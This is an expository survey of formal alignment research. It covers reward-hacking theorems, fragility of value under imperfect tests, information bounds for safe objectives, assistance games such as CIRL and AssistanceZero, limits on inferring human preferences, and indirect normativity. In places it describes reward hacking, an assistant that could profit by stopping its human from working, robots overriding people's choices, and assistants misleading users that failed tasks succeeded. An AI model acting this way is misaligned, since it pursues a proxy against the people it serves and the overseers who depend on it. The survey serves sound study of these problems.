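"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random. If random choices are allowed, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning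 only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy raises expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being linear. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so a reward function works like a uniform slope over the space of visit counts.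 If one slope rises to the north and another to the east, a step north-west climbs the first and descends the second. Such a step exists unless both slopes rise in the same direction or one is flat.

The theorem needs only a set of policies with room for a small step in every direction, so it still applies when the set is limited to policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to finite sets. The original paper claimed that on any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. That is false for a set of exactly two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are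 Exploitable* (2026) gives the corrected condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory to errors in an agent's learned model of its environment, where it finds a similar impossibility result but no comparable exception for finite sets.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. A robot learning to wash dishes would not find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict, and its own guarantee covers only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

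Hackability also does not mean hacking will occur. Pan and colleagues optimized deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five, although the theorem would class nearly any flawed proxy as hackable. The theorem does undermine the hope that a designer could write a reward for a narrow task and be sure that pursuing it would never conflict with people's broader values. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then check the policy itself before deployment.

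### What a test of values can guarantee

Developers might accept an imperfect proxy if they could test how closely it matched human values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this with two functions on the set X of world states. The human value function f gives each state's value to people, and g gives its value to the agent. The developers cannot make g equal f, but their training guarantees that g meets some condition of closeness to f before they deploy the agent.

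The agent acts through an optimizer, which takes a starting probability for each state, the function g, and a power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities do not change. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. The function g is η-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the expected value of f in this limit is at most η. It is catastrophic if this holds when η is the lowest value of f.

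Their first example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent assigns the same values, except that it values the crash at 1.0. Suppose the four outcomes start out equally likely, and the optimizer multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k·g), where g is the agent's value for that outcome, and rescales. The expected human value is then 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and about 0.006 at k = 50.

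Cross and colleagues proved that, if the set of states X is finite and people's ratings f give no state a perfect 1, a test that tolerates disagreement on a share β of states lets through some catastrophic agent ratings g exactly when β is at least 1/|X|. Below that threshold, the agent must agree with people about every state. A world of twenty switches has 2^20 states, about a million, so a single disagreement can be enough for catastrophe. If people rate some states a perfect 1, the test can tolerate slightly more disagreement, because a catastrophic g must be wrong about every one of those states and at least one other (provided f takes three or more values).

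The result is worse for a continuous world. Let X be an n-dimensional cube, and suppose training guarantees that, at a point drawn from some probability density, f and g differ by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some g meets this guarantee and is still catastrophic to optimize. Such a g can equal f outside a small region around the state people value least, where it has a spike. The spike can be narrow enough that random sampling almost always misses it, but a strong optimizer will find it.

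This proof relies on value functions that can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose neither f nor g could change by more than 4.5 per unit of distance, with distance measured along the coordinate that changes most. Then a catastrophic g would have to differ from f by more than 0.1 over at least a tenth of a one-dimensional world, and a modest test would catch it. In twenty dimensions, however, the guaranteed share falls to 10^(−20), so a practical test could miss it.

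In a 2026 review, Neth objected to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on the grounds that a sensible proxy might include every attribute and simplify only how they trade off. Cross and colleagues show that this isn't safe either. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people value some point on the Pareto frontier (the states where no attribute can rise without another falling) at η or less. For example, an agent running a restaurant may be rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction and still serve as many terrible meals as the budget allows. However, the agent does end up on the frontier, and outright catastrophe requires an oddly shaped set of possible states.

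These theorems all show that a bad g exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. The paper acknowledges this and calls the function with the spike "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces. A simplicity prior is the obvious candidate, but as with AIXI, the result would depend on the choice of universal machine.

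### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that nearly every proxy is dangerous. They treat the true reward r* as random and ask how many bits of information about it the proxy must carry. The setting has a set of outcomes, a set of policies, and an environment that determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent knows the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist because rewards depend only on outcomes, so training a system to imitate human actions would not count.

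Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot that falls over and stays down achieves roughly V₀. The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected reward from an expert optimizer whose objective was chosen without that information. The paper assumes that V̄ is close to zero and well below V₀, since a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

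The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. D measures how different two biased coins are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where the coins land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. The term σ̄ is the standard deviation of the reward under the best uninformed objective.

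The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and the agent will choose the highest-ranked one it can. If each outcome is reachable with probability one in a million, roughly the top million outcomes in the proxy's ranking have to be good.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues apply it to a coding agent that maintains an energy grid, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

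The formula gives such totals only for extreme inputs. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, much less than the data developers already use to train large models. For D to reach terabytes, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 2 to the power of minus several trillion. Also, the relevant quantity is the information needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which may be far less than it takes to write out a particular one.

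The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because people's preferences generalize. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and replaces p with the attainability of the most attainable group. According to the paper, this changes little if every outcome in a group is attainable under the same conditions. But "the lights stay on" is a broad group, and a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome within it. Then p is close to 1, and the factor that was supposed to make the requirement prohibitive disappears. The theorem formalizes the worry that human values take too much information to specify, and shows that the worry depends on how well values generalize.

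A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law in the paper, concerns moderately capable agents. A penalty keeps the agent close to a harmless baseline, and a parameter λ controls how far the agent may depart from that baseline in pursuit of the proxy. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy and a value of λ that together do better than V₀, as long as some of the harmless baseline policies are sometimes better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding them. Cross and colleagues also favour limits on optimization, and suggest quantilizers, agents that choose an action from the top few per cent instead of the very best.

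### Many requirements instead of one objective

A designer who can't write down one adequate objective might still be able to write down many partial ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds on this idea. It adapts PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when a model that does well on a sample of examples will also do well on new ones. The adapted version, Aligned-PAC, samples requirements as well as examples.

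Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of a loss function ℓ that scores errors, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for acceptable average loss. There is a distribution T over requirements, and the goal is to find a model h that makes

P[average loss of h on D exceeds τ]

as small as possible when the requirement is drawn from T. In their example of a self-driving car, one requirement limits how far the car departs from ordinary human driving, and another limits collisions in hazardous situations. With a single averaged objective, a tiny improvement on wide, empty roads could hide a serious failure in rare emergencies. With separate thresholds it can't, because a model earns nothing for beating a requirement it already meets.

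The learner sees only some requirements drawn from a larger collection T. The *mis-alignment gap* is the model's risk on all of T minus its risk on the training requirements. Risk here is the average squared amount by which the model exceeds a threshold. A tester can estimate the gap within ε using on the order of 1/ε² fresh examples and as many fresh requirements, and no method can do better in the worst case. These results hold for models of any size or complexity.

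A simpler theorem gives a guarantee for a model that passes every test. Suppose a tester wants 95 per cent confidence of catching any model that violates more than 1 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. The tester needs 600 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. The guarantee holds only if the model is final before the tester draws the tests. If developers use the failures to improve the model, they need a new sample or an analysis that accounts for reusing the old one.

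The theorem about training has stronger assumptions. One model in the class must satisfy almost every requirement with some slack γ. There must also be a training procedure that, for any weighting of the requirements, finds a model with nearly the lowest possible weighted loss. The algorithm repeatedly trains a model, then increases the weight of the requirements that the model did badly on. Choosing at random among the resulting models satisfies every training requirement on average, but an individual model may still fail badly. With 1,000 requirements, an effective slack of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires training about 32,000 models.

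Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't establish when a model that meets the training requirements will also meet unseen ones. Their validation theorems can be used to detect a failure to generalize but not to prevent it. Because each requirement uses an average, it also allows the spikes that Cross and colleagues describe. A model can meet every requirement and still behave disastrously in situations that are very unlikely under all the distributions, and a powerful agent may steer towards those situations.

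### The four tests

All five formulations define their terms precisely, and they make one part of the alignment problem exact, namely the harm from leaving something out of an objective. But each starts with the true objective as a given symbol (U, R₁, f, r* or the distribution T), and none includes a method for obtaining it from actual people. The name "mis-alignment gap" is therefore misleading. The gap measures the difference between two sets of requirements that designers wrote, so a model can have no gap and still do something that everyone forgot to prohibit.

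The answers can be checked. For example, the two-policy counterexample to the finite-set theorem takes a minute to verify. It is harder to check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system, because nobody can list all the attributes people value or measure how attainable a future is.

Trivial solutions appear throughout these formalizations. A constant reward is unhackable, switching the machine off is the safest choice in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case, and a model that does nothing satisfies any list that contains only prohibitions. Skalse and colleagues' definitions explicitly exclude constant rewards, and Goldilocks' Law requires performance above the harmless baseline. Aligned-PAC leaves it to whoever chooses T to rule out trivial solutions.

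These results differ in how much they help with real systems. Since nearly every proxy is hackable, the theorem doesn't help a developer tell which of two reward models is safer. The advice to limit optimization is more useful, and developers already follow it when they stop training early or penalize a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. The Aligned-PAC certificate comes closest to something a developer could run today, provided someone has written the requirements.

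## Assistance games, in which a machine must learn what a person wants

The theorems about proxies describe what happens when a machine maximizes something other than a person's true objective. In an assistance game, the two players are a person and a machine, and they share one payoff. Only the person knows what the payoff depends on, so the machine has to learn her true objective in order to do well.

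The standard definition of an assistance game comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with applying these methods directly. A robot that watches someone in the morning might learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get some. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert also can't interpret teaching correctly, because someone showing it how to make coffee will explain each step and point out where the spare supplies are, which is an inefficient way to get a cup.

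### The game and its reduction to one player

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two agents, a human and a robot. Each has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a parameter that encodes what the human wants. θ comes from a set Θ of possible values and never changes.

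The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step both players see the state, choose actions, and see what the other chose. They both collect the reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so unlike AIXI it has no reward signal to tamper with.

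A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total reward. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but they may do so because teaching and learning can raise the shared reward.

Cooperative games in which the players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other might have seen. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which only one player knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process with a single decision-maker and |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of world state and θ value.

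The single decision-maker is like a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator picks the robot's action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human knows θ and takes the action the rule assigns to it. The coordinator then rules out any values of θ that don't fit her action and updates the probabilities of the rest. Every pair of human and robot policies has a coordinator plan that earns the same reward, so an optimal robot can act on only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

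With three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator must still choose among 3^10 = 59,049 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for this exponential search without losing optimality. The human knows everything the robot knows, so for any fixed plan of how the robot will respond, one can find her best action for each θ separately. In the example, this takes 30 comparisons per plan. The method also does not require the human to be perfectly rational.

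The reduction assumes that someone can program both players, or that the two can agree on a plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible with real people.

### Paperclips and staples

Their worked example shows what teaching can add. A person and a robot make office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth

θp + (1 − θ)q,

where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

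The robot gets no more information after the person's move, so it should act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible. It makes 90 paperclips if that average is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the person shows her preference by making whatever is worth most to her at that moment. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If θ is actually 0.49, her staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.

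She would do better to make one of each. Her own items would then be worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but a robot that expects a demonstration would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each. The robot's items would be worth 4.1 more, for a total of 51.

The total value is 51 whatever θ is if the person makes one of each, and 92θ if she makes two paperclips. Making one of each is therefore better than making two paperclips if θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55) and, by symmetry, better than making two staples if θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45). A robot that expects her to teach in this way still estimates θ as 0.5, the average of that range, and makes 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

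Averaged over all values of θ, demonstration earns 69 and teaching about 69.27, almost as much as the 69.28 the pair would earn if the robot knew θ exactly. The gain from teaching is small because demonstration misleads the robot only when the person is nearly indifferent. A person who teaches badly can do worse than one who demonstrates. If she makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the average falls to about 68.1.

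Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with expert demonstration in a simulated navigation task, where a robot watched a path across a grid and inferred which areas were valuable. In one example, the expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching path visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that learned from teaching paths lost less reward afterwards than robots that learned from expert paths. The "human" was also a program, and it knew how the robot would interpret its path.

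Real people may not know how the robot will interpret their actions. The paperclip game has another stable solution, in which the robot treats two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A person with θ = 0.9 who knows this code makes two staples and gets a payoff of 81.2. If she doesn't know it, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 staples, and her payoff is 10.8 instead of the 82.8 she would have got under the ordinary code. To choose the right code, a robot needs to know how the person it is helping turns her wishes into actions.

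### Solving the game at scale

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. A reward learner first infers a reward function from human feedback and then acts to maximize it. In an assistance game the robot can learn and act at the same time. Suppose a person wants either paperclips or staples, which are in different rooms off the same corridor. An assistant can walk down the corridor while she is still deciding, and ask her only when it has to choose a door. A reward learner has to find out which she wants before it moves. But an assistant has to plan around what it may learn later, which takes much more computation.

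Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. The human sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't, so the blueprint is θ. The pair gains one point each time either player correctly places or removes a block, and loses one for each mistake.

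Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the person with a fixed program that imitated recorded players. Shah and colleagues had shown that when the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary partially observable decision process. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but it learned to build almost nothing. They think this happened because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

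The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead. AlphaZero's search requires the result and value of each move, but an assistant doesn't know either, because both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and each block of the finished house. Its search uses these predictions to simulate what might happen next.

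| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best tuned version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The tuned version of PPO earned points only for its own blocks, which made its reward less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this seemingly harmless change could be dangerous, because an assistant could then gain by doing the work itself and stopping the human from building. The shared payoff removes that incentive.

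Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper. Participants rated the expert's helpfulness 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the imitator's 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. The study left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought single moves were hard to judge in isolation. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than that method.

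*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for a simpler game, which the same human and assistant play many times. In each round the human sees a hidden fact, and the assistant sees only the human's action. The paper measures performance by "assistance regret", the gap between what the two earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

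Even a simple version of this game involves a computationally hard problem. If the human has only k signals, the pair must choose k robot responses that together suit as many situations as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best coverage. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses the same number as the threshold in one of its proofs.

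### The model of the person

To learn from what a person does, a robot uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) · P(θ).

The prior P(θ) is part of the game. The term P(action | θ) models how the person's behaviour depends on her goals. In theory this term also follows from the game, because she plays her half of the optimal solution, but with a real person the designer has to supply it.

A common model of the person's behaviour is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λ·v), where v is the action's value to the person. If λ is 0, she acts at random, and as λ grows, she chooses the best action more reliably. In the navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots learned best with an intermediate λ. A robot that assumes λ is 0 learns nothing from her behaviour, while one that assumes she acts perfectly can't distinguish between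 the many reward functions that make the same path optimal.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the model of the person matters by building eight models of human players and training an assistant with each. Two of the models learned only to build well. In five minutes they completed 96 and 97 per cent of a house, compared with 42 per cent for real people, and they were the worst at predicting what real people would do. The assistants trained with these two models performed worst when tested with the other models. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, and completed 44 per cent. The most successful assistance game so far therefore depended on data about human behaviour as well as on the theory of rational choice.

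People may also not know their own θ. In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that methods can fail if they assume a person chooses almost optimally when that person is still learning what they want. For example, someone may order an unfamiliar dish out of curiosity, and a robot that treats the order as evidence of a settled taste would be wrong.

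Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how wrong a model of human behavior can be before it leads to the wrong reward function, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They concluded that even mild errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Some errors are harmless, though. For example, a robot with the wrong λ misjudges the strength of all preferences by the same factor but still ranks the options correctly.

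A wrong assumption about patience can be worse. Suppose a person values A at 10 and B at 15, but anything she has to wait a day for is worth half as much to her. If she can have A today or B tomorrow, she will usually take A, because B is worth only 7.5 to her now. Suppose the robot knows both λ and the value of A, and exactly how often she chooses A, but wrongly assumes that a day's wait reduces a thing's value to her by only 10 per cent. It then solves 10 − 0.9B = 2.5 and concludes that B is worth about 8.3. If it can later give her either one immediately, it will give her A, although she values B more.

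### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

A robot might try to learn from a person's behaviour both her goals and the model of how she acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not contain enough information for this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes, and her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). They assume that the robot already knows π, so it can predict what she would do in every situation, and ask whether it can work out R.

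A machine can't determine what a person wants from the person's behavior alone, without assumptions about how the person plans. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, which describes how the person acts. For any π and any R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because p could ignore its input and always return π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does.

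A second construction reverses her goals. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that it does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a person in the paperclip game makes two staples. She may be rational with θ = 0.1, so that she prefers staples and has chosen her best option, or anti-rational with θ = 0.9, so that she prefers paperclips and has chosen her worst option. If the robot responds with 90 staples, they are worth 81 to her in the first case and 9 in the second. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same action in every situation. Whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with her behavior makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

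Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and reward (p, R), much as AIXI's prior does. Suppose that program is K bits long for the true pair. A slightly longer program can compute the person's policy π from the pair, then output a planner that always returns π, paired with a reward that is always zero. Another can output a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Both wrong explanations take at most K + c bits, where c is small. The reversed pair (−p, −R) also takes only slightly more than K bits, because the program only has to negate p and R.

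A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest wrong ones, so the preference would favour a wrong answer. A true account of a person has to include the details of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. All these results assume a "reasonable" programming language in which a few basic operations are short. As with AIXI, someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

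### What further assumptions can supply

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A robot would need some of them too.

Anti-rational people would not necessarily have died out, because a person who wants to starve and always chooses the worst way of doing it eats as well as anyone else. The designer can rule out the reversed explanation with one assumption about goals. If the designer assumes that people don't want to be burned, then a person who pulls her hand off a hot stove is not anti-rational. To rule out a planner that ignores goals, the designer also needs an assumption about planners, such as that a person with different goals would behave differently.

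Stuart Russell, who worked on the 2016 definition of the game, also helped develop the broader assumption that people do as well as they can with limited time and computing power. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts that a designer could predict and use to narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could work in theory but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

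In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes more generally that machines should be uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. Uncertainty about goals is useful only if the machine also has a correct rule for reducing it. It helps a robot that has the right model of a person but doesn't yet know her θ, but not one that can't tell R from −R. If the robot gives both the same probability, every action has an expected reward of zero, so it has no reason to help the person or avoid harming her.

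Another approach is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the four tens. She acts the same way in both cases, but the first decision process uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. An observer would have to know which of Alice's brain states represent the cards and which represent Bob to tell the two processes apart.

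A robot that knows a person's goals may still override her choices. If she makes mistakes, a robot that maximizes R can gain by taking decisions away from her, or by changing her so that she makes them better. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in situations where her behaviour serves her own goals badly. But under this definition, a robot that leaves her as imperfect as it found her also counts as overriding her, because there is no neutral baseline. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. The off-switch game concerns the narrower question of whether a robot should let a person shut it down.

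### Several people

The standard game has one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to a group with competing objectives. They noted that this would resemble mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to make rules for people who may misrepresent what they want.

The paperclip example shows why. Suppose two people have θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.35, and the robot acts on the average of the values they report. If both are honest, the average is 0.525 and the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to each person. If the first person claims her θ is 1, the average rises to 0.675 and the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 63 to her and 31.5 to the other person. The shared payoff gives a single human a reason to teach the robot accurately, but when there are two, each may have a reason to mislead it. The designer must also decide how to weigh one person's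 interests against another's.

### The four tests

An assistance game is precisely defined, so two people given the same states, actions, reward function and prior will compute the same best expected payoff. But θ, which represents what the person wants, is defined only within the game. No one has specified what fact about a real person's brain or behaviour would make a given value of θ correct, although some researchers have tried to write formulas that pick out a particular person and her values.

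Results within the game can be checked mathematically. The thresholds of 41/92 and 51/92 follow from a few lines of algebra, and the reduction to one player is a theorem. But no proof can show that a particular model fits a real person. Even a model that predicts her actions correctly may be wrong about what she wants, because a model that treats her as rational and one that treats her as anti-rational can make identical predictions.

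A robot that does nothing scores badly in both the paperclip game and the Minecraft game, so inactivity is not a trivial solution. A designer can still make the problem trivial by giving Θ only one member, which leaves the robot nothing to learn. If Θ leaves out what the person wants, the robot may become nearly certain of a wrong value, and no later evidence can correct the mistake because the right value has a probability of zero.

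Assistance games bear more directly on real systems than AIXI does, since people have already used an assistant trained this way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way too. One model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another, which can see the task, would score the conversation. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to make the user think that a failed task had succeeded. But the assistant would maximize the second model's score, which is a proxy for what the user wants. Training would also select a network that does well in the game, and that network may not stay uncertain about what people want when it meets users whose goals are unlike those in training.

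## Formulas meant to denote a person's values

An assistance game leaves open which θ is correct for a real person. To settle this, some researchers write a mathematical expression whose value, if anyone could compute it, would be what a particular person would want after long reflection. They propose giving this expression to a powerful maximizer as its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

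A definition can be exact even if nobody can evaluate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them, but the prime number theorem shows that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime. The hope is that an AI could similarly estimate what a person would conclude after centuries of thought, without simulating those centuries.

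### Christiano's hypothetical deliberator

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) presented what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution.

The definition begins with a recording of what one person perceives (her inputs) and how she responds (her outputs). Many programs would turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. The definition gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does, so the shortest ones dominate. One such program simply stores the recording, but its length grows with the recording. Once the recording contains more information than a description of her brain, a program that simulates her brain is shorter (apart from random noise, which either program would have to store). The result, called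 H, gives a response to any input, including inputs she never received.

The next step is to place H in an imaginary environment, also defined mathematically. The simulated person has a safe place to think, a great deal of time, and a computer with unlimited power. She could use the computer to study philosophy, run copies of herself as colleagues, or design better reasoners and consult them.

At the end she outputs a single number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. The calculation is fixed in advance and takes no input from the AI, but the AI's decision can still affect U. The simulated person can use her computer to model worlds that contain the AI, look at what it does there, and set U according to how well things turn out, so the calculation contains a copy of the AI's decision. An agent has to reason in a particular way to take this into account. Updateless decision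 theory, which chooses a policy for all the situations in which an agent's reasoning occurs, is one attempt to describe that reasoning.

Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she would rate a bold plan at 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance that she would rate it 0. It is sure that she would rate a cautious plan, which includes asking living people what they want, at 0.8. The bold plan has an expected value of 0.72, so the AI chooses the cautious plan. People can work out that a thoughtful deliberator would probably favour asking, so an AI as capable as they are should be able to as well.

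*Indirect decision theory*, by Christiano, considers the same kind of delegation for decision theory. An AI could value each action by how a person would judge it after idealized reflection, instead of valuing outcomes. Christiano was unsure whether this was a satisfactory replacement for maximizing the value of outcomes, but he was not convinced that people must solve decision theory before they build an AI.

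### Asking the world a different question

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses an event in the real world and does not need a recording of a person. A user receives a file q, spends some time thinking, and produces a file r. The AI's goal depends on what r would have been if q had been a different question.

In simplified form, the answer to a new question q′ is

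A(q′) = read_r(run(put_q(w, q′))).

Here w is a mathematical model of the world at the moment the user receives q. The function put_q replaces q with q′ and changes nothing else, run moves the world forward in time, and read_r extracts whatever is then in the place where r was. Nobody knows the true w, so the calculation covers many possible worlds and gives simpler ones more weight.

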